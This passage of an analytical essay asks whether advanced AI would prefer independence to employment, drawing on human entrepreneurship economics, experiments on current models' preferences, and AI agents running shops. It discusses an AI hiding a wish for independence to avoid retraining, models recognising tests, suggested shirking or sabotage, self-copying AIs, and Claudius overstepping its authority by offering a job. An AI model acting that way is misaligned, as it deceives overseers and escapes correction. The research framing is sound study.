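Customers' preferences can also depend on which agents other people use. In the earlier bargaining example, two agents that each refused to take less than 6 out of 10 lost the whole deal. But if most agents will accept 4, a stubborn agent usually gets 6, while two accommodating agents get 5 each. When one agent in five is stubborn, both kinds earn 4.8 on average, so buyers have no reason to switch and both could stay in use indefinitely. Buyers would presumably want agents that obey them but are stubborn with suppliers, though the insecure-code experiment suggests that developers can't count on keeping such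 traits separate.

Willing service seems the more likely result as long as people decide which AIs to run and can tell what those AIs are like. Based on Ely and Szentes's model, small mistakes in that judgment could add up. If AIs could pay for copies of themselves, people's preferences would matter much less.

Suppose two self-owned AIs, and any copies they make, can each save enough in a year to pay for one more copy. The first AI and its copies spend their savings on more copies, while the second AI spends its savings on malaria research. After ten years, there would be 1,024 AIs in the first group, including the original, and still only one AI funding malaria research. The copies would also compete for work and push pay down towards the cost of computing, which might leave the second AI with nothing to spend on malaria.

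## What human choices between self-employment and employment show

Humans are the only intelligent workers who have chosen between self-employment and employment in large numbers, and many say they would like to be independent. Naked Capitalism's *The Desire to Be "Your Own Boss" in America* describes an American survey of 46,993 people in which 62% said they would rather be their own boss and 35% said they would rather be an employee. But people can say this without giving anything up, and most working Americans have an employer. Economists have learned more from what people give up to work for themselves.

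### What the self-employed earn

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most people who went into business earned less at first than they would have in a job, and that their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years, the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than they would have in a job. The gap was similar under other measures of business income, and he could not explain it by less able employees choosing self-employment. He concluded that the nonfinancial benefits of self-employment must be substantial.

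Hamilton inferred those benefits from an earnings gap he couldn't otherwise explain, so errors in measuring that gap would look like a taste for independence. Owners can hide income from the tax authorities more easily than employees can. If the owner in the example reported only three-quarters of her income, she actually made $52,000, and the gap was 13%. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, say that allowing for underreporting weakens Hamilton's result, but that the median self-employed person still seems to earn less than they would as an employee.

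Taxes also affect the choices of honest owners, because governments tax income but not the freedom of self-employment. If a job pays $10,000 more than a business and the tax rate is 30%, the owner gives up only $7,000 after tax. Someone who values her freedom at $8,000 would choose the business, though she would take the job if there were no tax.

Business owners also invest their savings, often putting much of their wealth into a single firm. Owners should want extra returns for that risk, but Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found that private businesses in the United States returned no more than shares in public companies. The researchers suggested that owners might enjoy running a business, be attracted to a small chance of a large gain, or overestimate their firm's chances of survival.

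But the puzzle may be limited to the period first studied. Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied the same method to later data and found that private businesses earned much higher returns than public shares in every period between 1999 and 2007, though the gap narrowed in 2008–2010. Her results weaken the claim that owners accept poor returns on their savings, but they don't affect Hamilton's finding about earnings.

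### Why people start businesses

Hurst and Pugsley used a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting businesses. Founders could state up to two reasons for doing so in their own words.

| Reason for starting the business | Share of founders who gave it |
|---|---|
| Nonfinancial benefits | 50.5% |
| A good idea or a new product | 40.6% |
| Income | 34.1% |
| Lack of other job options | 3.8% |
| Other | 15.7% |

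The nonfinancial category includes much more than a dislike of bosses, so the 50.5% does not measure how many people want to escape authority. Founders mentioned enjoying the work 218 times, but mentioned being their own boss, or being tired of working for others, only 155 times, or about one founder in eight. Some of the rest may also have wanted to be their own boss without ranking it among their top two reasons.

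Only about a quarter of the founders wanted their business to be as big as possible, and the median founder expected to have four employees after five years. Founders with nonfinancial motives were less interested in growth than those with a new idea or product. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that the control and flexibility some owners value may shrink as a firm grows. Many small business owners are plumbers, lawyers or shopkeepers who offer an existing service to existing customers. If the AI that designs medicines acquired their motives, it would probably want to run something like a one-person consultancy rather than a giant drug company.

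In a later paper, *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice*, Hurst and Pugsley treat owning a business as something people buy more of as they get richer, like holidays. Wealthy people can better afford to earn less in return for being their own boss. By the same logic, an AI with a mild taste for independence might be content to work for someone else while it was poor and leave once it had savings, if it could legally save.

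In *Being Independent is a Great Thing*, Benz and Frey (2008) found that self-employed people reported being more satisfied with their work than employees did, regardless of income or hours. They argue that people value how decisions are made as well as the results, and call this procedural utility. They found the same gap across 23 countries in *The value of doing what you like* (2008).

*The Value of Autonomy*, an earlier version of the 23-country study, attributed the gap directly to autonomy, while the published version attributes it mainly to autonomy and more interesting work. An employer can provide interesting work without giving up authority, so if the medicine designer mostly wanted hard problems, a good job would satisfy it. People who like self-employment are more likely to choose it and stay in it, so these comparisons may overstate how much a typical employee would gain by becoming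 self-employed.

### Do the most able people become entrepreneurs?

Theories that sort people by talent or judgement predict that the ablest will run firms, yet the self-employed have, on average, about the same education and test scores as employees. Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, argue that this average combines owners of incorporated businesses with a very different group, the rest of the self-employed, which includes many carpenters and truck drivers. Incorporation brings fees and paperwork, but it limits what the owner can lose, which is most useful for large and risky projects.

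Levine and Rubinstein found that few owners change their legal form. Of the people who ended a period of self-employment with an incorporated business, 85% had started with one. This reduces the concern that the comparison is misleading because successful owners incorporate later.

The data come from a government survey of workers aged 25 to 55 between 1995 and 2012, and a second survey that followed 12,686 people from 1979, when they were young. In the first survey, the median incorporated owner earned about 35% more per hour than the median employee, and about 80% more than the median unincorporated owner. Unincorporated owners outnumber incorporated ones, which explains why earlier studies found that self-employment pays badly.

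In the second survey, people who later owned incorporated businesses had scored higher on an aptitude test when they were young and had higher self-esteem. They were also more likely to have broken rules, for example by stealing, taking drugs or getting into trouble with the police. People who had both high scores and a history of rule-breaking were especially likely to own an incorporated business later.

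Ability alone had a fairly small effect. The odds of running an incorporated business rather than being an employee were 6.4% higher for someone at the 60th percentile on the aptitude test than for someone at the median. If the same trend held up to the 99th percentile, the odds there would be about 35% higher than at the median. So if 4 in 100 median scorers ran incorporated businesses and the rest had jobs, about 5 in 100 scorers at the 99th percentile would run one.

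Family income and sex mattered at least as much. An extra $100,000 of family income raised the odds by more than 55%, even after allowing for the person's own traits, and a woman's odds were about half those of a similar man. An able person without money may find it hard to start a large business, and an AI that can't own property would have a more extreme version of the same problem.

Able people also tend to do well as employees. Levine and Rubinstein compared the earnings of white men who worked full time. Those who became incorporated owners had already earned, on average, about $28,000 a year more as employees than similar men who didn't. When they switched, their annual earnings rose by a further 29% of the average employee's pay. The median increase was about a third as large, so a few very successful founders account for much of the average increase. Men who became unincorporated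 owners typically earned $0.85 less per hour than they had as employees.

Levine and Rubinstein stress that people chose to start these businesses, so the results don't show what would happen if a randomly selected employee started one. The results also cover only the range of human ability, and a superintelligent AI would be far outside it. Within that range, able people are somewhat more likely to found substantial businesses, but most of them work for someone else.

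Clever teenagers who broke the rules were more likely to found incorporated businesses than equally clever teenagers who stayed out of trouble. An AI trained to be both capable and compliant may be more like the teenagers who stayed out of trouble. This is only an analogy, since nobody knows whether the traits that made teenagers shoplift have any equivalent in an AI.

### Experiments on the value of control

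A person who leaves her job to work for herself might value control for its own sake or want what it brings, such as interesting work. Experimenters can separate these motives by fixing what each choice pays.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different question. They separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Suppose a winning bet pays $10, and a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner has a 65% chance. Betting on her partner is then worth $6.50 on average and betting on herself is worth $6, so she should bet on her partner if she cares only about money.

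Given their stated beliefs, the participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this, because the comparison uses the participants' own estimates of their chances.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied authority over another person, in a game similar to Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates. One participant could keep the right to choose a project or give that right to a subordinate. Both could then pay to search for information about the projects before whoever held the right chose one. The participants in charge often kept their authority when they would have earned more by giving it away. They also searched more than was worthwhile, and many subordinates searched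 too little.

In a lecture on the same experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of subordinates made no effort, even though effort would have earned them money. He also found that people who were more averse to losses were more likely to keep their authority. They may have seen delegating as losing something they owned.

People might also keep authority because they dislike the risks of delegating. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They first found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between making a decision and delegating it. On those terms, each option was a gamble with known odds and payoffs. They then asked the participant to price the same two gambles with no decision attached.

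If a participant is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, but later values the gamble from keeping it at 50 and the gamble from delegating it at 60, she must have valued the right to decide at 10, because that right made up for the worse gamble. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights in this way. They suggest this could help explain why managers value power and why some people become self-employed.

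*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes one study in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they could unless they were allowed to adjust the results slightly, and another in which people preferred that others not affect their payoffs. If managers feel the same way, some may refuse to give a superintelligent AI the final say even when they would gain by it. Their preference for control could therefore keep AI systems in subordinate roles, whatever the systems wanted.

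These experiments are better evidence than the earnings gap that people value control for its own sake. But choosing a bet for a few dollars is very different from choosing a career, so the size of the control premium may not carry over. If it did, a premium of 8% to 15% would explain less than half of Hamilton's 35% earnings gap. The rest would have to come from factors such as hidden income, enjoyable work and misplaced optimism.

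The experiments also measure different kinds of control. In the quiz, participants wanted their earnings to depend on themselves, which is close to independence. In the authority game, they also wanted to make choices for someone else, which is closer to being a boss. An AI could want one kind of control without wanting the other.

### Which human motives an AI could share

Whether an AI would have a similar taste for control depends on why people have it. An AI could pick up a human motive by learning to imitate human writing, or have the same motive because it serves the AI's other goals. The table gives a rough judgement for each proposed cause.

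| Cause of the human pattern | Could an AI learn it from human text? | Could it serve an AI's other goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of taking orders | Yes | Yes, if the orders conflict with those goals |
| Enjoyment of particular work | Yes | Yes, if its goals depend on that work |
| Desire for status | Yes | Sometimes, if status attracts customers or resources |
| Optimism about success | Possibly | Rarely, since misjudging the odds usually leads to worse choices |
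| Flexible hours | Only by imitation | Slightly, if it wants to choose when to use its computing |
| Lower taxes or hidden income | Only by imitation | Only if it can own income that a government taxes |

Dislike of taking orders is the motive most likely to carry over to an AI, because an AI could acquire it in both ways. A language model learns from the writing of many people who say they want to be their own boss, and it might come to say the same. But that writing also describes many people who follow instructions at work, and developers usually train the model further to follow instructions itself. Even a model that imitated people faithfully would reproduce the gap between the 62% who say they would rather be their own boss and the much smaller number who are.

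People may also value control partly because keeping it has usually worked out well for them, and continue to value it in experiments where it costs them money. Similarly, if an AI was rewarded in training on thousands of tasks that went better when it kept control, it might learn to keep control even when it no longer helped. None of the experiments on people tested this explanation.

Optimism should matter less for a superintelligent AI, because it should be much better than people at predicting whether a business will fail. A person who overestimates her restaurant's chances may find out only after spending her savings. If optimism is a large part of why people start businesses, a superintelligent AI would have less reason than people do to start one.

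The flexible hours and tax advantages of self-employment have no clear counterpart for an AI. Some founders in Hurst and Pugsley's survey wanted to work from home or look after their children, but an AI has no children. An AI that can't own property has no income to hide from tax authorities, though its owner might.

Intelligence by itself also seems unlikely to produce a taste for independence. Levine and Rubinstein found that people who took a cut in hourly pay to become self-employed tended to have average test scores, while higher scorers tended to start businesses that paid them more. If intelligence did produce such a taste, one might expect the most intelligent people to give up the most money to work for themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because able people have better opportunities in business and may not have to choose between money and freedom.

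Even if an AI acquired a human taste for control, that taste might be too weak to affect its choices. In the model of AI firms by Imas and colleagues, an AI that coordinates at least as well as people gives up a quarter or more of its output by working alone. Participants in the quiz experiment gave up at most 15% for control, on average. An AI with a taste that strong would take a job unless it also expected its employer to interfere with its goals.

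## Experiments on what current AI models prefer

Nobody appears to have offered an AI model a direct choice between working for itself, running a business and working under a manager. Researchers have instead let models choose between tasks, asked them what they would change about themselves, given them dull work and unfair pay, and had them invest money or look for a job. These experiments can show whether current models have the kinds of likes and dislikes that lead people to change jobs. But the results are hard to interpret because a model's answer can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

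### Which tasks models choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models from ten companies. The researchers showed a model two tasks, asked it to pick one and had it start work on its choice. They count the choice as a revealed preference because a model that picks the longer of two lists, for example, then has to work through it.

In one experiment, models chose between a list of items and one twice as long. Some lists involved tedious work, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others involved creative work, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When the amount of writing was the same, the models usually picked the shorter list more often for tedious work than for creative work. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

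The models avoided long lists more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, so wanting to write less can't be the only reason for their choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are averse to tedium. But all the tedious tasks had right answers and the creative ones were open-ended, so a model trying to avoid mistakes would have made the same choices.

Models also chose which of two questions to answer, most of them from Quora. They generally preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product or making an ethical judgment. Wang and colleagues then added questions designed to produce the kind of essay that models write when free to choose a topic. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from people. The researchers call this seeking "leisure", though it could also mean that models tend to choose whatever they were most likely to write anyway.

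The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. This could be a problem for an employer. If the AI that designs medicines could choose its own tasks, it might put off the analysis that would show its manager's favourite drug doesn't work.

The experiment closest to a choice of career used GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to prefer tasks from professional, scientific and technical services. Real estate ranked last, and retail and finance were also unpopular. The models agreed less about industries than about types of question. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for types of question, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

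Simon's theory supports employment most strongly when the worker doesn't care which task the employer chooses. These models seem to care, but the experiments can't show how much. A model that picks science over real estate 97 times out of 100 has a consistent preference, but it might switch to real estate for a very small reward.

Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to use models' preferences to make the models work harder and found no reliable effect. If this result holds more widely, an employer couldn't get a model to work harder by offering it things it appears to like. We would also have reason to doubt that the model would give up much to get them.

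None of these choices involved a boss, and an AI that preferred science to real estate could simply take a job in a laboratory.

### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also gave each model 20 sessions of "free time", 400 in all. Each session lasted at most ten turns and started with a fresh virtual computer. The model could run programs, use the web and stop at any time.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models were more likely to get confused by the tools and give up early. The researchers sorted the sessions into web research, research synthesis, creative writing, mathematical visualisation and a remaining group of mostly error-filled sessions.

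They don't describe any session in which a model sought money, more computing power or a way to escape human control, but they don't report checking for this, so a few such sessions could have gone unmentioned. A model with ten turns and no later session to prepare for would also have much less reason than Omohundro's chess robot to acquire anything.

When the researchers asked for essays on any subject instead, the models wrote very similar ones. Another AI model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. Twenty people would be unlikely to choose memory so often, so the similarity suggests that the essays reflect something common to the models' training.

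### Autonomy in a task and autonomy from other people

Some developers publish preference tests in a system card, a document that describes how they tested a new model. *Task Preferences*, a page from an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic compared the model's choices across 3,600 artificial tasks. The model tended to prefer tasks with more "agency", meaning complex tasks that left it room to explore on its own. The page says this was the first model to show a statistically significant preference of this kind, but *Overview*, another page of the same summary, says it was the first to show a significant preference for difficult tasks.

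Even if the first account is right, an employer could satisfy a preference for agency in this sense by giving the AI a complex task and letting it decide the details. Across all the models Anthropic tested, the best predictors of preferences were a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty.

Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked about a more personal kind of autonomy. He took 32 qualities from psychological questionnaires, paired each with every other, and asked four models which quality in each pair a future update to them should improve. A quality's score is the share of its pairs in which it was chosen.

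| Group of qualities | Average share of contests won |
|---|---|
| Moral qualities, such as honesty | 62.2% |
| Having a clear idea of oneself | 61.2% |
| Having a coherent identity | 60.8% |
| Connection to oneself | 60.7% |
| Self-direction | 42.0% |
| Self-esteem | 25.5% |

Honesty ranked highest, winning 84.3% of its contests. The bottom third included resisting other people's influence, being independent of their judgments and being free from pressure to meet their expectations. Yazan describes the models' ideal self as deferential, but none of the six groups was about obedience, so the models could not choose it.

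A low score might also mean that a model already considers itself independent enough, just as a rich person asked what she would like more of might not say money. The low scores are harder to interpret as a general view about AI because Claude Sonnet 5 chose freedom from pressure more often when the update was for another AI assistant than when it was for itself, which raised that quality's score by 14.5 percentage points.

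These were stated preferences, and the models gave up nothing by expressing them. For two of the four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, nearly half of the clear choices reversed when Yazan swapped the order of the options. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, although the order effect didn't favour any particular quality because he asked every question in both orders.

### Dull work and stated politics

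Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions change the opinions that models express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. They varied four things:

- **The work.** A manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
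- **The pay.** The four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits that depended on performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a system run by humans.
- **The manager.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **The threat.** Some models learned that poor workers might be shut down and replaced, and others heard nothing about it.

Afterwards the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those whose work the manager had repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the system they worked under. The shift was roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, or 2% to 5% of the scale. Ratings changed most for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings also became more favourable to unions and redistribution, but the other two models' ratings did not.

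Pay and treatment made no large difference. Models may not care about fair pay, or they may not have cared about these credits, since the researchers don't mention anything the credits could buy. A human worker might not mind losing a coin flip for credits she couldn't spend. The result is therefore weak evidence about an AI that needed money for computing power or malaria research.

The changes could outlast a single session. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. In one note, Gemini advised future copies to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The notes were rarely political, but copies that read notes from the repetitive work also expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. If the medicine designer kept notes from a badly managed project, later copies might start work with a worse opinion of the laboratory.

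Imas, Hall and Nguyen measured the models' opinions but didn't test whether the models worked less hard or tried to leave. They suggested that a model with such opinions might shirk or sabotage its work, and planned to study this next.

### Playing the part of a worker

Language models learn from writing that includes novels, memoirs and online complaints about work. When a prompt describes a worker whose manager keeps rejecting good work without explanation, a likely continuation is that the worker becomes resentful. The model can write that continuation without any lasting resentment of its own. Imas, Hall and Nguyen accept that their models may have been role-playing in this way, and cite Anthropic research on how Claude takes on different "personas" in different situations.

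One reader of the study put this objection more strongly, arguing that human workers develop political views partly because they have bodies, bills and wages to worry about. The models had none of these, so the reader thought they were just continuing a familiar kind of story.

Role-play could explain most of the results in this section. A model trained to play a helpful assistant might choose honesty over self-esteem because such an assistant would. Given free time, it might write about silence and memory because people commonly imagine a thoughtful machine doing so. But Wang and colleagues point out that a helpful assistant shouldn't mind tedious work, since much of what people want assistants for is tedious. Either the models are playing a more complicated role than their developers intended, or some of their preferences come from something other than role-play.

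An employer might not care whether an AI is resentful or only playing a resentful worker, since either could do as much damage to a laboratory. The difference matters more for predicting what the AI will do, because a role can change with the prompt. Resentment that comes from a prompt about a bad manager might disappear with a new prompt. An AI with a steady preference for working alone should choose to do so under many descriptions of the same job.

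### When the question changes the answer

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how much the form of the question matters. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and free time, in five formats:

- choosing between two outcomes;
- deciding how much of a stated cost to accept in return for points, with the cost described in numbers;
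- making the same decision with the cost described in words;
- giving an exchange rate between one outcome and another;
- predicting which of two outcomes it would choose.

Hung calculated that 87.6% of the variation distinguishing one model's preferences from another's changed with the format, while only 12.4% held across formats. For example, one model might accept a loss of memory more readily than a loss of computing power, while another does the opposite. If they swap answers when the format changes, their answers in either format don't show a lasting difference between them.

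Some of this could have been noise, so he simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. The figure averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

Rankings from two similar formats, choosing an outcome and predicting that choice, had a correlation of 0.99. But the rankings from choosing an outcome had almost no correlation with those from trading a numerical cost for points (0.01), and a slightly negative one with those from the version in words (-0.29). Hung admits that a scoring mistake in the last format could explain the negative figure, but not the general lack of agreement.

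He estimates that if researchers asked a model once in one format, only about 5% of the variation in its measured preferences would appear again in another such test. Researchers would need about 38 formats, with five repetitions each, to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases. Repeating the same question more often would help much less than adding formats.

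The 87.6% covers only differences between models, not tastes they share. Hung's other figures suggest that shared tastes are somewhat more stable. A little over a third of the variation in how the models as a group ranked the outcomes held across formats. It is therefore safer to claim that current models tend to dislike something than that one model dislikes it more than another does, though neither claim is very safe.

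### What researchers could measure reliably

Hung also calculated how reliably the five formats together distinguished the models on each outcome. A score of 1 means perfect reliability, and 0 means he couldn't tell any differences between the models from noise.

| Outcome | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.89 |
| Criticism | 0.77 |
| Engaging work | 0.62 |
| Repetitive work | 0.46 |
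| Free time | 0.38 |
| Shutdown | 0.31 |
| Restrictions on what the model can do | 0.23 |
| Less computing power | 0.00 |

Human oversight, the outcome closest to having a boss, was the only one of the 15 to score above 0.8. The models differed from each other on oversight in much the same way whichever format Hung used, but he doesn't report whether they preferred more oversight or less. The score of zero for computing power could mean that the models all had similar preferences about losing it, or that their answers were too erratic to compare, so it doesn't show that they are indifferent to losing it.

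These results come from only five models, because the method needed a complete set of answers. Hung had to drop Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the questions, and two other models, mostly because of unusable answers. When he asked Claude Opus 4.8 for exchange rates, every answer he could score was exactly zero. A model that answers this way about being shut down might have no preference about it, or it might have learned to avoid the subject.

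None of the study's five formats made a model carry out a task it had chosen, which is another gap that matters when comparing the study with the work of Wang and colleagues. Hung designed such a format but didn't build it. He also didn't test people, whose stated and revealed preferences often differ too. His results are a good reason to distrust a preference measured in only one way, but they don't show that models have no preferences.

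### Consistent answers to one kind of question

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models have coherent preferences. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models chose more coherently. Mikaelson and colleagues, also in 2025, offered models points for accepting drawbacks such as shutdown. According to Hung, they found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested, and none in 54.2%.

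Wang and colleagues had models do the tasks they chose and found, as Mazeika did, that more capable models had more coherent preferences. A model has incoherent preferences if, for example, it picks science over retail, retail over real estate, and real estate over science. On the Quora questions, more capable models made circular choices like these less often. On the work tasks, part of the trend may have come from weaker models favouring an option because of its position on the page. For Llama 3.3 70B, position alone gave the first option odds of 257 to 1.

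*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) helps explain how both groups could be right. In its experiments, twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The models almost always ranked investments consistently and never preferred one that was clearly worse. But when the two investments were identical, most models nearly always picked the one labeled with the same letter. Adding a third option that nobody should want also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two over the other.

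A model can therefore give consistent answers to one kind of question and different answers to another. Context can matter as well as wording. Hung describes a study by Trhlik and colleagues in which changing a model's setting typically changed its exchange rates by a factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that would do two hours of dull work for an hour of free time in one setting might do about five in another.

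### Risk, money and a choice of jobs

All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment disliked risk, some much more than others. They estimated each model's caution, b, from this formula:

value = average return - b × (standard deviation² + average return²)

The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary. Estimates of b ranged from about 0.0031 for one version of Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. The table applies these estimates to two possible investments.

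| Investment | Average return | Standard deviation | Value to Qwen 3 | Value to Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5% | 10% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Riskier | 12% | 40% | 6.6 | -7.9 |

Qwen 3 should prefer the riskier investment and Ministral 3 the safer one. In Kihlstrom and Laffont's theory, the least cautious people become owners, so Qwen 3 would run the business and Ministral 3 would work for it.

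This falls far short of showing that Qwen 3 wants to own a business. The models chose an imaginary portfolio by giving a single letter, and they had nothing to lose. Buchanan and Foster also trained a version of Llama 3.1 to have two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one cautious, and its choices closely matched both. If caution determined which AI systems became entrepreneurs, developers could largely decide which ones did through training.

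In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small, openly available models to divide a sum between themselves and another player who couldn't punish them for a low offer. Most models offered about half. When the researchers presented the same mathematical problem as a currency trade instead, offers generally fell towards zero. An AI running a shop might likewise share its profits or keep them all, depending on whether the situation resembled a fairness experiment.

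Cook and colleagues also gave models a job-search task. A model received an unemployment benefit each day and an offer of a permanent job at a stated wage. It could accept the job or wait for another offer. The researchers used its decisions to estimate its patience, meaning how much it valued tomorrow's income compared with today's.

Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, today's offer is 80, and the model knows that tomorrow's will be 100. Waiting costs it 30 today and earns it 20 more on every later day. It should wait if it values tomorrow's income at more than 60% of today's. Nearly any human worker would wait, but the average estimates of this percentage for these models generally fell between 20% and 80%, so some would accept today's offer.

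An AI that impatient would find it hard to become independent. Even with a daily discount factor of 80%, it would value a computer it could buy in 30 days at about 0.1% of what the same computer would be worth to it today, so it would have almost no reason to save. But the estimates varied widely, and most models seemed more patient in problems about jobs than in problems about selling an asset. Many also recognised the job search as a well-known economic model, so they may have been recalling a textbook answer.

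The experiment offered no way to be self-employed, and the researchers told the models to maximise their lifetime income. It therefore measured how the models pursued that goal rather than whether they would like having a job.

Two other studies come close to the missing experiment. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), models play human workers in a simulated labour market. An employed worker can resist AI, learn new skills, move to another occupation or quit, but can't start a business. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between two tasks, which may benefit a user, somebody else, nobody or the model itself, or decline both. This separates working for others from working for oneself better than most designs do. But the researchers still choose the tasks, so a model that picked work for its own benefit would still be under their authority.

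### From trained assistants to superintelligence

Developers trained most of these models to be helpful assistants, which probably explains some of their deference. Hung compared Llama 3.1 and Hermes, two models that started from the same weights but were then trained differently. Their preferences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), although much of the difference may be due to Hermes giving many unusable answers. A superintelligent AI might be trained quite differently, for instance through years of practice at running companies, and its preferences could then differ just as much from those of current models.

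Developers may not have intended some of these preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody has an obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work or real estate. They couldn't test the models as they were before assistant training, so they don't know where the preferences came from.

More capable models avoided tedium more and chose more consistently, so a superintelligent AI might have firmer preferences than any model today. But the 20 models also differed in age, maker and training, and any of these could have produced the trends. Even if the trends continued, they would predict a stronger dislike of tedious tasks such as sorting words, but not necessarily of having a manager.

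Current tests are least informative about preferences that depend on having a long-term plan. A model that will answer one question and stop has no use for a laboratory of its own, but an AI that expected to work on malaria for twenty years might gain a great deal from owning one, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom give. Acquiring a long-term project could make an AI that had shown no interest in independence want it very much, even if its basic tastes stayed the same.

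A more capable AI would also be better at recognising a test. Imas, Hall and Nguyen saw clear signs in their models' writing that some knew they were in a study. Wang and colleagues think this matters less in their experiments, because a model can't easily guess whether it is supposed to prefer crossword clues or temperature conversions. It could much more easily guess what its developer hoped to hear about working under a manager. An AI that wanted independence, and expected its developer to retrain it for saying so, would have good reason to choose the job.

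## How AI agents have run businesses and organised themselves so far

Since 2025, companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses with real customers and money. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents organised themselves without being asked. These actions are better evidence of the agents' abilities than questionnaire answers would be, but weaker evidence of their preferences, because the agents that ran businesses had not chosen to do so.

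### A shopkeeper and its boss

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in the real world, put a version of Claude, which Anthropic named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told it to make a profit. Claudius could choose products and set prices, but people had chosen its role and its goal.

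In an early month-long trial running a store, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money by selling goods below cost and giving discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

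A second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, went much better. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened in New York and London. The more capable model was only one possible cause. Anthropic also gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and records of what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts that rule among its most useful changes. Many employees had also grown tired of haggling by then.

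Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, but Anthropic thinks simulations are limited in what they can show, and set up the real shop partly to see what happened in situations nobody had planned for. Many such situations arose. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and Claudius was ready to agree until another employee mentioned the law. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

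Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted about eight requests for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

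Cash and Claudius ran on the same AI model and had many of the same weaknesses, so Ide and Talamàs's economic model would predict that a manager like Cash adds little. Clothius, a third agent that designed T-shirts and other custom goods, helped the shop more than Cash did, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job.

Anthropic suspects that many of the models' mistakes as shopkeepers came from training them to be helpful, which led them to treat customers the way a friend would. A developer who wanted a good AI entrepreneur might have to train away some of the helpfulness that makes a model a pleasant assistant, and couldn't be sure what else would change.

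In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods on behalf of employees. One agent said its human had let it spend under $5 on a gift for itself, and it asked for 19 ping-pong balls, which it called "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". This is a rare case of an AI buying something for itself. The purchase would not help the agent work for itself, but probably nothing for sale would have.

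### A café with an AI manager

In 2026, Andon Labs put the agent Luna in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco. In mid-April, it opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes the café as entirely run by a chatbot, with a human barista following orders.
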